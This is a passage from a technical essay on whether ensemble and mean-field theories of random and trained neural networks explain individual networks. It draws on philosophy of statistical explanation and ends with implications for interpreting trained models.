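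Maheswaranathan and colleagues turned each network's fixed points into a graph. They started the network near each fixed point 100 times and recorded where the activity went, which gave the probability of moving from one point to another. These graphs were very similar across architectures. When the task was to produce a sine wave of a given frequency, each frequency had one fixed point with a slightly unstable oscillation around it. In a third task, the networks added up one of two noisy signals, and every architecture did this along an approximate line of fixed points.

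The geometry of the activity differed more, as measured by how well a linear transformation could align two networks' responses to the same inputs. Networks clustered by architecture and output function, and some trained networks were more like untrained networks with the same output function than trained networks with a different one. Someone who compared only the geometry could therefore mistake the effect of a design choice for something the network had learned.

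The agreement between graphs has limits. Maheswaranathan and colleagues left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which were fewer than 10% of the total but the most likely to differ. On the task of adding up signals, the arrangement of fixed points still depended on the output function. Most of their comparisons were between architectures, so they are weaker evidence of how two runs of the same architecture differ.

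Later work found larger differences between such runs. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical settings learned qualitatively different solutions to several tasks, although their outputs during training were the same. The solutions fell into a handful of classes, each with its own simplified dynamics. A network's activity in response to the training stimuli only partly predicted its class. A theory could predict how often each class occurs without predicting which class a given network will belong to.

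Huang, Singh and colleagues call this variety solution degeneracy. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (NeurIPS 2025), they trained 3,400 networks on four tasks and compared their behavior, dynamics and weights. Networks trained on more complex tasks had more similar dynamics but less similar weights. Larger networks were more alike in all three respects. Two networks can therefore have dynamics typical of the same ensemble even if their weights have little in common.

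Newer work still finds differences between training runs. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks with adaptive time constants* (2026) describes networks that learned to generate rhythms of several frequencies. Training on the same task with the same error measure produced several internal structures, but the relative independence of the units that generated the slow theta rhythm was largely present in every run. Repeated training can therefore help distinguish recurring features from those specific to one run.

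Repeated training, however, shows only the solutions that the training method tends to find. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to find others by training networks one after another on the same task. Each new network is penalized more the better its activity can be linearly predicted from that of any earlier network. The solutions found this way stored information in patterns of activity that changed over time, rather than in fixed points or regions of very slow activity. They sometimes did better than standard solutions on difficult inputs unlike those in training.

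If networks can solve a task without fixed points, the graphs of fixed points that trained networks share reflect the training method as well as the task.

### Typical solutions and the ones algorithms find

A much simpler problem, the perceptron with binary weights, shows how far a trained network can be from the typical solution. A perceptron is a single unit that multiplies each of N inputs by a weight, adds the results, and outputs whether the sum is positive. In this problem, each weight is either +1 or −1, and the unit must learn random outputs for P random input patterns.

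Any given set of weights gets each answer right with probability one half. Since there are 2^N possible sets, the average number of solutions is

$$2^{N}\times 2^{-P}=2^{\,N-P}.$$

The average number of solutions would suggest that solutions exist until P reaches N. In a typical instance they run out at about P = 0.83N, and above that point the average comes from rare instances with a great many solutions. Below 0.83N, the number of solutions grows exponentially with N, and one can treat them as an ensemble in which each is equally likely.

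Haiping Huang and Yoshiyuki Kabashima calculated in 2014 that the typical member of this ensemble is isolated, meaning that reaching any other solution requires flipping a number of weights proportional to N. An algorithm that changes a few weights at a time should have almost no chance of finding such a solution, yet simple algorithms of this kind solve large instances.

Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015) explained the discrepancy in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance in Neural Networks with Discrete Synapses*. They gave more weight to solutions with many others nearby, instead of counting all solutions equally, and found dense regions that contain exponentially many solutions but only an exponentially small share of the total. Simple algorithms end up in these regions. When the answers come from another perceptron instead of being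 random, solutions in the dense regions also predict new answers better than typical solutions do.

Suppose, for illustration, that a problem has e^100 isolated solutions and e^80 solutions in dense regions. A solution picked at random has about a two-in-a-billion chance of being in a dense region, but a training algorithm might end in one nearly every time. A mathematically correct theory of the typical solution could therefore be wrong about almost every trained perceptron.

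Abbe, Li and Sly later proved part of this picture for a symmetric version of the problem. With few enough patterns, an efficient algorithm finds solutions in a rare, well-connected cluster, even though almost all solutions are isolated.

Whether a trained network is typical depends on the ensemble, which could be all networks that perform the task or only those that a particular algorithm produces from random starting weights. Training from many seeds samples only the second ensemble. Resampling uses a third, a distribution fitted to a trained network, so a successful test doesn't show that the network is typical of all networks that perform the task.

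### When the average of working networks does not work

Averaging over many successful networks may not be safer than relying on one, because the average of several solutions need not be a solution. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) demonstrated this with a single model neuron in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*. The neuron has five voltage-dependent currents, and the strength of each depends on its maximal conductance. They varied the five maximal conductances at random and kept the combinations that produced one spike per burst. A model with the average conductances of this group fired three spikes per burst.

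The average fails because the working combinations form a curved region, and their mean lies outside it. For example, if a system works whenever the product of two parameters is close to 1, the pairs (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) both work. Their average is about (2.1, 2.1), which fails because its product is about 4.5.

Neural networks have an additional problem because their units are numbered arbitrarily. Unit 17 in one trained network may do the job of unit 402 in another. Tanh units also have a sign symmetry, so flipping the signs of one unit's weights gives an equally good network, but averaging the two networks cancels that unit's connections. Guth and colleagues faced a similar problem when they combined covariance matrices from several trained networks. A direct average would have been meaningless, so they first had to rotate the networks into a common set of coordinates.

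The resampling test draws complete networks instead of averaging their weights, but it can still fail for the same geometric reason if the fitted distribution has the wrong shape. A single Gaussian fitted to the curved region above would put many of its draws in the middle, where the product is wrong. Several Gaussians placed along the curve would do better.

### A proposal that links learning to self-averaging

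In the single-author paper *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (November 2026), Martin hypothesizes that learning is strongest at the point where networks are about to stop being typical.

For a layer with weight matrix **W** and N rows, Martin calculates the eigenvalues λ of **W**ᵀ**W**/N. In many trained networks, the density of large eigenvalues falls roughly as a power law,

$$\rho(\lambda)\propto\lambda^{-\alpha},$$

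and he reports that α is often close to 2 in the best-trained layers. His examples include layers of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. He takes a value well above 2 to mean that the layer has learned too little, and a value below 2 to mean that it has overfitted, or adapted to its training examples at the expense of new ones.

One argument that α = 2 is special concerns how much eigenvalues of different sizes contribute to their sum. Eigenvalues between λ and a fixed multiple of λ contribute an amount proportional to λ^(2−α), so at α = 2 every such range contributes equally. When α is above 2, the largest eigenvalues contribute little, and when it is below 2, they dominate.

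M independent random numbers with this density and a smallest possible value of 1 illustrate the connection with self-averaging. The largest is typically about M^(1/(α−1)). For α = 2.5 and M = 1,000, it is about 100 and the sum is about 3,000, so the largest number contributes about 3%. With a million numbers, its share falls to about 0.3%, and the average varies less from sample to sample. For α = 1.5, the largest number is a substantial part of the sum however large M is, so the average continues to differ from sample to sample. For α = 2, the largest number's share shrinks only as 1/ln M.

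Martin also looks for a second kind of failure, which he calls a correlation trap. He shuffles all the entries of a trained weight matrix, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. The eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix should lie in the range known for random matrices. Any that lie clearly beyond it are traps, which he takes as a sign of overfitting.

His main example is a three-layer network trained for a very long time on images of handwritten digits. Its accuracy on the training images reached 100% after about 100,000 steps. Its accuracy on new images peaked at about a million steps and then fell. Traps appeared as that accuracy began to fall, and the average α dropped below 2 somewhat later.

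This agrees with the proposal but does not test its central claim. The exponent α describes how unequal the eigenvalues are within one layer, whereas self-averaging concerns how much a quantity differs between networks. If a layer had eigenvalues 1, ½, ⅓, and so on in every trained network, the density would have α = 2, but the eigenvalues would not vary between networks. Martin's argument holds only if the eigenvalues vary from one training run to another, either independently or together. One could check this by training many networks at each of several widths and measuring whether the variation in the sum stops shrinking when α reaches 2.

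The results of Guth and colleagues count somewhat against the proposal. In their CIFAR-10 networks, the weight covariances of separately trained networks became more alike as the networks grew wider, and the large eigenvalues fell exponentially with rank instead of following a power law. An exponential fall with rank corresponds to an eigenvalue density proportional to 1/λ, or α = 1, which would mean severe overfitting under Martin's classification. His fitting procedure might give a higher α because it also sets where the tail begins. But these networks classified new images well, and their learned covariances were close to self-averaging.

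## Whether explaining the typical network explains a single one

Suppose someone draws a network with N = 10,000 and g = 1.5, runs it, and finds a positive largest Lyapunov exponent. Mean-field theory predicts that almost every network drawn this way is chaotic. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about whether a fact about almost all cases explains an individual one, and the answer for this network depends on what counts as an explanation.

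The ensemble contains exceptions, such as draws whose weights are all close to zero. This network has 100 million weights with a standard deviation of 0.015. The probability that all of them are smaller in magnitude than 1/10,000, which would be enough to bring the network to rest, is about 1 in 10^(227 million). An account of explanation still has to cover such a draw, even though nobody will ever see one.

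### High probability and the choice of reference class

According to Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, explaining an event means showing that one should have expected it. In a deductive explanation, general laws and particular facts entail the event. In an inductive-statistical explanation, they only make it very probable. For the network, the argument would be:

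- The probability that a network drawn with g = 1.5 and N = 10,000 is chaotic is r.
- Someone drew this network in that way.
- Therefore, with inductive support r, this network is chaotic.

Hempel required r to be close to 1 but set no minimum.

He also saw that such arguments can conflict. In his example, Jones is infected with malaria, and 90% of infected people fall ill. But Jones also carries one copy of the sickle-cell gene, and 95% of carriers don't fall ill. Both statistics are true, so one of them seems to explain the result whether or not Jones falls ill.

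The same thing can happen with networks. If we copy each weight J_ij above the diagonal of the chaotic network's matrix onto J_ji below it, the new weights are still Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.015, but they are symmetric, so the network's activity settles to a fixed point. Someone who knew only the size of the weights would expect chaos, and would need to know about the symmetry to expect a fixed point.

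Hempel's solution is the requirement of maximal specificity. An argument explains an event only if the event's probability stays the same in every narrower class to which one knows the individual belongs. Hans Reichenbach had a similar rule, to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but it concerns how strongly to believe that something will happen, whereas someone who asks why the network is chaotic already knows that it is.

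The argument above meets the requirement if one knows only g and N, but fails it if one knows the weights, however close r is to 1. This is because the network also belongs to the class of networks with exactly those weights, where chaos has probability 1, apart from exceptional starting states. The argument fails even if nobody has run the simulation, because Hempel idealizes a person's knowledge as including everything that follows from it. Learning the weights therefore replaces the statistical explanation with a deductive one. Coffa (1974), in *Hempel's ambiguity*, objected that this theory departs drastically from what people had understood statistical explanations to be. The objection seems fair here, since whether a network's strong weights explain its chaos shouldn't depend on who has looked at them.

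### Statistical relevance and chance

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, warned against modeling inductive explanation on deductive explanation. In his statistical-relevance model, an explanation need not be an argument, and it can explain an improbable outcome just as well as a probable one. To explain an outcome, one divides a class by every factor that changes the outcome's probability, then states which subclass the individual belongs to.

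Mean-field theory fits this model better than it fits Hempel's, because it shows how the probability of chaos varies with the network's parameters. In a large network with independent weights, the probability is nearly 0 for g below 1 and nearly 1 for g above 1. Correlation between reciprocal weights shifts this threshold, so it is also relevant.

But the division has to continue until no relevant factor remains. In a deterministic network, it can continue until the weights and the starting state fix the outcome, and every probability is then 0 or 1. Salmon's reason for accepting probabilities between these values doesn't apply to such a network. In *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, he calls it untenable to allow only deductive explanations when physics suggests that the universe is indeterministic.

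Peter Railton made this restriction explicit in 1978. On his account, one explains why a nucleus decayed by deriving its chance of decaying from physical theory and adding, as a separate fact, that it did decay. The chance must be real, so for the network the account could apply at most to the drawing of the weights. If a computer drew them with a pseudorandom generator, even that step was deterministic. In 1981 Railton added a more permissive idea. He imagined an ideal text containing every causal detail behind an event, and counted any information about that text as explanatory to some degree, including information about how easily the outcome could have been different. Mean-field theory provides such information about the 10,000-unit network, since it shows that nearly any other draw with the same gain would also have produced a chaotic network.

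### Explaining a probability or an outcome

Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, rejects both Hempel's and Salmon's accounts. He argues that an explanation must identify something that would have changed the outcome if it had been different. A probability fails this test, because a radium atom might still have decayed if its probability of decaying had been lower. For Woodward, statistical mechanics explains why an ice cube is overwhelmingly likely to melt in warm water, but that probability does not explain why a particular ice cube melts.

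By the same reasoning, mean-field theory explains why a network drawn with g = 1.5 is very likely to be chaotic, but adds no further explanation of why a particular one is. It also would not explain why 1,000 such networks were all chaotic, because it gives only a probability for that result too.

Woodward also raises a problem about continuous quantities. The weights are real numbers, so the probability of drawing exactly this matrix was zero, and the same presumably holds for the exact value of its Lyapunov exponent. Those who think low probabilities can explain must decide whether zero can, while those who think only high ones can must replace the exact value with an interval, and some interval around it always has a high probability. A defender could reply that for a self-averaging quantity the interval narrows as N grows. That makes the prediction impressive, but it still doesn't identify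 what the value depends on.

On this view, even an improbable single outcome can have an explanation. Woodward discusses a standard example in which Jones has paresis, a late complication that only untreated syphilis causes and that develops in about a quarter of untreated patients. Jones would not have paresis without the syphilis, so the syphilis explains it, regardless of how likely untreated patients are to develop it.

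The size of the weights made a difference to whether this particular network is chaotic, so it is a cause of this kind. If all the weights are multiplied by 0.6, the radius of the disk that the network's eigenvalues fill shrinks from 1.5 to 0.9, and the activity dies out.

This also helps with the objection that a chaotic network and a freak draw with tiny weights share the same g. They share g as a parameter of the distribution, but each matrix also has a realized gain, the standard deviation of its entries multiplied by √N. The realized gain is 1.5 for the chaotic network and at most 0.01 for the freak draw. Changing it can stop the chaos, while changing the distribution's parameter after the draw has no effect on the network. The two values nearly always agree in large networks, so physicists rarely need to distinguish them.

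A realized gain of 1.5 isn't enough for chaos, because the symmetric copy has the same gain and isn't chaotic. Kadmon identifies disorder in the connections as the source of chaos, but the symmetric copy is also disordered. To produce chaos, the weights must be asymmetric as well as strong and irregular.

The accounts differ most clearly on improbable outcomes. In the row-balanced networks with a strong structured pair of vectors, about three draws in ten have a real leading eigenvalue, and these tend to settle at a fixed point instead of a cycle. Hempel could not explain a fixed point from the ensemble, because a probability of three in ten is too low. Salmon could cite that same probability to explain either a fixed point or a cycle, if no other factor were relevant. Woodward would explain the fixed point by citing the network's real leading eigenvalue.

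### How many of the weights make a difference

Someone who has the weights can put them into the equations and watch two nearby states separate, so the ensemble seems to add nothing. Alan Garfinkel replied to a similar objection in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) with the example of a fox eating a rabbit. One could explain this by the large number of foxes, or by the exact path that brought the rabbit within reach of this fox at this moment. If the rabbit had taken a slightly different path, another fox might have eaten it. The exact path therefore explains why this fox ate the rabbit at this moment, but it is too detailed to explain why the rabbit died instead of surviving.

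Changing one weight by 1% would eventually change every unit's trajectory, but would almost certainly leave the network chaotic. Explaining why the network follows this particular trajectory therefore requires the full list of weights, most of which is unnecessary for explaining why the network is chaotic instead of at rest.

Some details of a network's connection matrix provably don't affect its Lyapunov exponent. Renumbering the units leaves the exponent unchanged, as does reversing the signs of all connections between one unit and the others. Combining these operations gives more than 10^38,000 different matrices with exactly the same exponent.

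Michael Strevens developed the idea into a procedure in *Depth* (2008). One starts with a causal model that entails the event, then removes details or makes them less specific as long as the model still entails the event. The details that cannot be removed are the ones that made the difference. For the network, one can remove the numbering of the units and much of the information about signs. But one cannot reduce the matrix to "independent-looking weights with a realized gain of 1.5", because that description does not entail chaos.

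Excluding symmetric matrices does not solve the problem, because other arrangements of the weights also prevent chaos. For example, one could delete every self-connection and every connection from a higher-numbered unit to a lower-numbered one, then multiply the remaining weights by √2. The realized gain would still be about 1.5, but the network would have no loops. Unit 1 would receive no input, so its activity would decay to zero, followed by that of unit 2, and so on through the whole network. Nobody has a complete list of such arrangements to exclude. One could limit the claim to "nearly all matrices with this gain", but then it would not entail that a particular network is chaotic. Adding the condition "and arranged so as to be chaotic" would assume what one wanted to explain.

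The network's leading eigenvalue has a real part of about 1.5, and any value above 1 makes the resting state unstable. This one number is enough to explain why the network doesn't stay at rest after a small disturbance. It doesn't explain why the resulting activity is chaotic, since the symmetric copy also has a leading eigenvalue above 1 but isn't chaotic.

### Explanation by typicality

In statistical mechanics, Joel Lebowitz and Sheldon Goldstein explain the behavior of gases by what is typical. On their account, a gas released from one half of a box spreads through the whole box because it is spread out in the overwhelming majority of its possible microscopic states. Frigg (2010), in *Why Typicality Does Not Explain the Approach to Equilibrium*, defines a member of a set as typical, with respect to a property and a measure of size, if it has the property and the members without it make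 up at most a tiny fraction ε of the set. For the network, the set contains all 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, the property is chaos, and the measure is the Gaussian distribution with g = 1.5.

In *The Logic of Typicality*, Crane and Wilhelm (2019) regard facts about what is typical as explanatory. In *Typical*, Wilhelm (2022) gives a general theory of how such facts explain and argues that typicality differs from probability.

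Frigg objects that a set's size does not draw a system into it. In an example he borrows from Jos Uffink, the states along a single trajectory take up no volume, so nearly all states lie off it, yet a system that starts on the trajectory never leaves it. To explain why a gas spreads, one also has to show that its dynamics carry it into the large set. Goldstein requires that the dynamics not be "ridiculously special" but, as Frigg points out, doesn't define the phrase. In a companion paper, *Typicality and the approach to equilibrium in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics* (2010), Frigg rejects two of three typicality explanations because they ignore the dynamics, and finds the third promising.

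Mean-field theory largely avoids this objection. It describes most weight matrices, each of which determines a dynamics, and it calculates what those dynamics do. Frigg and Werndl (2012), in *Demystifying typicality*, repair the explanation for gases in a similar way, by arguing that typical dynamics have the property needed to reach equilibrium. Filomeno, in *Typicality of Dynamics and Laws of Nature*, finds that in several areas of physics a stable pattern likewise appears under most possible underlying dynamics.

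The choice of measure is harder to defend. Under the Gaussian distribution for g = 0.9, nearly all matrices in the same set give networks that go to rest. Chaos is typical only under a measure like the Gaussian one, and not by two other standards that Crane and Wilhelm describe. One counts members, so a property is typical if it has strictly fewer exceptions than the whole set has members. The other is topological and requires the exceptions to form a thin set in a precise sense. Chaos fails both for every g, because the exceptions include the matrices with all weights below 1/10,000. There are as many of these as there are matrices altogether, and they fill a solid region around zero, which is not thin.

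A single matrix also belongs to many ensembles:

| Ensemble that contains the network's matrix | Behavior of its members |
|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian weights, g = 1.5 | Nearly all chaotic |
| Independent Gaussian weights, g = 0.9 | Nearly all at rest |
| This matrix multiplied by a factor drawn evenly between 0 and 1 | About two thirds at rest |
| Symmetric weights in 99% of draws and independent weights in 1%, g = 1.5 | About 99% at fixed points |

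One can dismiss the ensemble with g = 0.9 because weights this large would be extremely improbable in it. The mixture in the last row is harder to dismiss because it makes the matrix only 100 times less probable than the first ensemble does, and examining the matrix more closely cannot increase that factor. Nearly all of the mixture's asymmetric members are chaotic, so narrowing the mixture to them, as Hempel's demand for specificity requires, gives the right answer here. But narrowing all the way leaves an ensemble with one member, whose behavior can no longer be explained by what most members do.

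Wilhelm addresses a related problem about belief in *The Typical Principle*, arguing that people should believe what is typical among the physically possible situations compatible with their evidence. If a scientist learns that a colleague prepared a gas in a special state that keeps it from spreading, the scientist shouldn't expect the gas to spread, even though gases typically do. Wilhelm also allows only measures of typicality that are used in physical laws, because an artificial measure could make almost anything typical.

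One reason to use the usual measure for a gas is that the dynamics preserve it. The network's dynamics give no such reason to choose one measure over weight matrices, because the weights never change and every measure is therefore preserved. The Gaussian measure with g = 1.5 is the right one only because someone drew the weights from it. Explaining this network by typicality therefore depends on how its weights arose, which one cannot always infer from the weights themselves.

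Facts that are each typical also need not be typical in combination, as Crane and Wilhelm show in their logic of typicality. Any given one of the 100 million weights is typically not the largest, yet one of them must be. So a network that is typical in being chaotic still has many features that hardly any other randomly drawn network shares.

### A parallel in evolutionary biology

Elliott Sober and Karen Neander disagreed over whether natural selection explains why an individual organism has its traits. Sober compared selection to a rule that admits children to a classroom only if they read at a third-grade level. The rule explains why every child in the room reads at that level, but not why any particular child does. Neander replied that selection does more than filter existing individuals. When a useful variant spreads, later variants that build on it become more likely to arise, so selection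 helps explain how new individuals come to have them.

Suppose someone draws 1,000 networks with gains between 0.5 and 1.5 and deletes those that go to rest. The deletion explains why all the remaining networks are chaotic. But each of them, such as network 412, would have been chaotic without it, so Sober is right here. Choosing g = 1.5 before the draw is more like what Neander had in mind, because it affects how the weights arise. If the programmer had multiplied the same random numbers by 0.009 instead of 0.015, the activity would have died out.

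So whether the choice of g explains why this network is chaotic depends on what counts as the same network. If a network is identical to its weight matrix, it could not have had other weights, because different weights would have made a different network. If it is a running program or a physical circuit, it could have had different weights. Joel Pust (2001) traced the biological dispute to a similar question, whether an organism could have had a different origin.

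### Showing that details do not matter

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that some highly simplified models explain even though they describe almost nothing about the real system accurately. On their view, such a model explains because there is an account of why the details that distinguish many systems don't affect their large-scale behavior, not because the model shares features with the real system.

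The derivation of mean-field theory gives such an account, because it shows why only the variance of the weight distribution, and not the rest of its shape, matters in large networks. A network whose weights are each independently +0.015 or −0.015 therefore behaves statistically like the Gaussian one.

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, raises three objections to Batterman and Rice's view. First, a simple model can explain a complicated system but not the other way around, and their view cannot account for this asymmetry. Second, their view may reduce to the one they reject, that a model explains through features it shares with the system. Third, an explanation that cites common features doesn't also have to explain why those features are common.

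The networks support the first two objections. The network with weights of ±0.015 and the Gaussian network belong to the same class, but the chaos of one doesn't explain the chaos of the other. Both are chaotic because of two features they share, strong weights and independent weights. As for the third objection, many simulated networks have independent weights because programmers draw them that way, but one can understand the networks' chaos without knowing why programmers do this.

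Povich (2018), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, adds that the renormalization group, which Batterman and Rice use to show that details are irrelevant, cannot by itself answer the questions they pose. Mean-field theory has the same limitation. The step that eliminates the details is identical for g = 0.9 and g = 1.5, so it can't explain why one network rests and the other is chaotic. Explaining that difference requires solving the resulting equations.

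### Whether the feedback loop is a mechanism

David Kaplan and Carl Craver (2011) set a stricter standard for neuroscience. They held that a model explains only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts, activities or organizational features of the real mechanism, and its mathematical dependencies correspond to causal relations among them. Lauren Ross (2015) disagreed, pointing out that the equations of neurons with very different ion channels can be reduced to the same simple model. The reduction explains why these neurons behave alike. Mazviita Chirimuuta (2014) argued that some models explain by showing why a computation is efficient, whatever mechanism carries it out. Chirimuuta's kind of explanation doesn't apply to an untrained random network, which performs no task, but Ross's does.

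Mean-field theory describes a loop in which the units' output produces fluctuating input, and the input produces output with the same statistics. Some of its variables plainly correspond to something real. For example, η(t) stands for the total input to a unit, which one can measure in the simulation. The correspondence is less obvious for C, which enters the calculation only after the disorder average, as Helias and Dahmen note. But one can also measure C in a single large network, so it describes that network too.

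The causal relations are harder to match. Individual outputs drive each unit through individual weights, and C summarizes their combined strength, but the average over 10,000 units does not itself act on any unit. The steady-state equation also requires input and output to be consistent at all delays at once, rather than describing a sequence of causes. In the discrete-time version, however, the outputs at each step determine the statistics of the input at the next, so the loop does describe a process in time.

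An intervention gives a more direct test. Choose units at random and hold their outputs at zero. Silencing a fraction f of them reduces the variance of the input by the same fraction, so the theory predicts that activity should die out when

$$g^2(1-f)<1.$$

For g = 1.5 this requires silencing about 56% of the units, and nearly any random choice of units should work. This prediction applies to a single network, concerns an operation on real parts, and requires no knowledge of individual connections. That seems enough to call the loop a mechanism of the whole population, with the units as its parts and their strong, irregular coupling as its organization. Someone who thinks a mechanism must specify which part acts on which would still call the loop a summary of a mechanism.

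This loop explains why the activity persists but not why it is chaotic, since constant and periodic activity can also be self-consistent. Explaining the chaos also requires the corresponding loop for small differences between two copies of the network.

### What the accounts imply for the three questions

Few of these philosophers wrote about random networks, so the table applies their premises to the 10,000-unit case. It shows whether mean-field theory would explain the answer to each question from the opening section.

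| Account | Why are networks drawn in this way chaotic? | Why is this network chaotic? | Why is unit 17 climbing now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel | Yes | Yes, for someone who doesn't know the weights | No, except from a perfect record of its past |
| Salmon | Yes | Only as far as one has divided the class | No |
| Woodward | Yes, if the question is about the probability | The probability doesn't, but the realized gain does | No |
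| Strevens | Yes | In part, because no short condition entails chaos | No |
| Wilhelm | Yes | Yes, given the right measure | No |
| Batterman and Rice | Yes | Yes, as a member of the class | No |
| Kaplan and Craver | Yes, if the loop is a mechanism | Yes, on the same condition | No |

The accounts come closest to agreeing about networks drawn in this way. Woodward differs from the others in insisting that the theory explains the probability of chaos, not how often it actually occurs. Kaplan and Craver would first ask whether the loop corresponds to real causes, whereas Batterman and Rice would only need to show that the details are irrelevant.

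The main disagreement about a particular network is whether an explanation must show that chaos was to be expected or identify what the chaos depends on. On the first view, the ensemble explains the chaos, at least until someone examines the weights. On the second, the explanation must include a property of this particular matrix. Mean-field theory still helps, because it shows that the property to look for in the 100 million weights is the realized gain, and it predicts what changing that gain would do. It doesn't rule out rare arrangements in which strong weights fail to produce chaos, so one still has to check a given matrix, usually by running the network.

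Unit 17 is the clearest case in which a unit's activity could be predicted without being explained. If the output function were the error function instead of tanh, the unit's exact past would determine its future in the limit of large N. By Hempel's standard, a law and a record of the past that together entail the climb would explain it. In Woodward's counterexample to that standard, Jones has paresis, which only untreated syphilis causes, so his paresis proves that he had syphilis but doesn't explain why he had it. The unit's past is likewise evidence of what the rest of the network is doing. If someone pushed unit 17 upward, its record would change, but a forecast based on the new record would be wrong because the push didn't come from the other units.

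According to its equation, unit 17 is climbing because its total input is currently greater than x₁₇. Explaining why the input is so large requires the other units' outputs and the weights that multiply them. The input is a sum of 10,000 such products, few of them larger than 0.05, so even a complete explanation would not single out a few connections as responsible.

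## What this means for interpreting a particular trained model

Someone with a trained model may want to know why it failed to learn, whether its activity is unusual, which part of it represents a concept, or why it gave a certain answer. The statistics of random networks are very useful for answering the first two questions but almost useless for the last two. They also provide a baseline for interpretation. If a method finds the same feature in a trained network and a random one, that is not evidence that training created the feature.

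### Why signals vanish or explode

In a feedforward network, signals pass through L layers of N units each and never return. Suppose the weights again have variance g²/N, and each unit outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise (engineers call this function ReLU). If the inputs to a layer have variance q, half of its units are silent on average and the mean squared output is q/2. The next layer multiplies this by g², so

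$$q_{l+1}=\frac{g^2}{2}\,q_l.$$

With g² = 1, each layer halves the signal's variance, so after 50 layers the signal has shrunk to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of its original size. With g² = 2 it stays the same size, and with g² = 3 it grows about 25,000-fold. The error signals sent backward during training change in the same way. At g² = 1 the early layers therefore receive almost no error signal, which explains why such a network fails to learn.

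This explanation holds for a single network because the variation between draws is small compared with the effect. In one draw, a layer's mean squared output differs from its expected value by a random relative amount with variance 5/N. For 50 layers of 1,000 units, these variances add up to 0.25, so the final mean square is typically off by a factor of about 1.6. By comparison, it shrinks by a factor of 10¹⁵ at g = 1.

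Ben Poole and colleagues applied mean-field theory to deep networks in 2016, and Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues used it in 2017 to predict how deep a trainable network can be. For tanh units, each layer multiplies the squared difference between two similar inputs by χ = g²⟨φ′(x)²⟩, the quantity that also marks local instability in recurrent networks. Different inputs become more alike with each layer if χ is below 1, while nearly identical inputs become unrelated if it is above 1. Below 1, the squared difference shrinks by a factor of e over 1/|ln χ| layers, which is about 9 layers for χ = 0.9 and 99 for χ = 0.99. Networks that start near χ = 1 can therefore learn at much greater depth.

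In *The edge of chaos*, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021) treated recurrent and feedforward networks in one theory and calculated corrections for finite width. These depend on the ratio of depth to width, as in the ReLU example. The corrections changed how far signals travel but did not appear to move the critical point, although Grosvenor and Jefferson advise skepticism about this because their expansion breaks down at that point.

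These theories describe networks before training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) treats them as the first step toward theories of wide networks during training. In those later theories, the internal activity of an infinitely wide network barely changes as it learns if the output weights have their usual scaling. If the output weights are smaller by another factor of √N, the internal activity changes and the network learns features of the data. Engineers now use this second scaling, called the maximal update parameterization, to find a good learning rate on a small model and transfer it to a large one.

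Modern networks also add each layer's output to a running total, called the residual stream, so a signal can no longer vanish but can still explode. If every layer adds an independent contribution as strong as the signal itself, 50 layers multiply the variance by 2⁵⁰. Scaling each contribution by 1/√50 limits the growth to a factor of about 2.7, and scaling by 1/50 nearly eliminates the growth. Both choices have a well-behaved limit at infinite depth, and Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

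### Whether a measurement is surprising

Ensemble theory can also predict what one should measure in an untrained network. A large recurrent tanh network with a realized gain of 2 should have an activity variance of about 1.92. If a trained network with that gain has a variance of 1.9, one can explain the variance without referring to the task. A variance of 0.5 would indicate structure that the gain does not capture.

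Dimension is easier to misread. Suppose a trained recurrent network of 1,000 units receives noise, and its slow fluctuations occupy 12 dimensions. This looks like the work of training, since 12 is far below 1,000. But a random network with an effective coupling of 0.95 would occupy

$$1000\times(1-0.95^2)^2\approx 9.5$$

dimensions. With an effective coupling of 0.8 the prediction is 130, and 12 would indeed be surprising. One therefore has to estimate the coupling before drawing any conclusion from the dimension.

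The measured dimension also depends on the length of the recording. Activity with D dimensions appears to have about 1/(1/D + 1/T) dimensions when measured from T independent samples. With 100 samples, the random network with 130 dimensions would appear to have only 57, so the baseline must use as much data as the measurement.

### Directions and single outputs

Suppose that the inputs to a network contain a yes-or-no variable u, equal to +1 or −1, along some direction **a**. A first layer with random weights **W** turns this into u**Wa**, so the direction **Wa** carries the variable in the layer's activity. Ensemble theory predicts the length of this vector relative to the rest of the activity, and hence how well someone could read u from the layer, but not the vector's direction. In a layer of 1,000 units, the directions from two random draws of **W** typically have a cosine of only about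 0.03. Finding the direction requires using the weights or training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a variable from a network's activity.

Properties of the ensemble also cannot explain the sign of a single output. Suppose an untrained network outputs +1.3 for an image. Reversing the signs of all its output weights gives an equally probable network that outputs −1.3. To explain the sign, one has to trace the computation in this particular network, for example by silencing units and seeing which ones change the output.

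Training can make outputs more predictable. In the limit where internal activity barely changes, a wide network trained by small steps to minimize squared error ends up making predictions by comparing new inputs with its training examples. A fixed function K, determined by the architecture, measures the similarity. Take two training examples with K = 0 between them and K = 1 for each with itself, and let their correct outputs be +1 and −1. If a new input has similarity 0.8 to the first example and 0.2 to the second, then the output is

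$$0.8\times(+1)+0.2\times(-1)=0.6,$$

provided that the network started with an output of zero. Every sufficiently wide draw gives nearly this answer, so the training examples explain it and the individual weights do not matter. But networks in this limit don't learn features, so the explanation does not extend to most models in use.

Some evidence suggests that realistic models can also share outputs. Simon and colleagues cite work on diffusion models, which generate images from random noise. Models with different architectures produced nearly identical images from the same noise. The training data and what the architectures have in common may therefore explain why such a model produces a particular image. If separate training runs give different answers to the same input, a theory of all the runs can at best give the probability of each answer.

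### Random networks as a baseline

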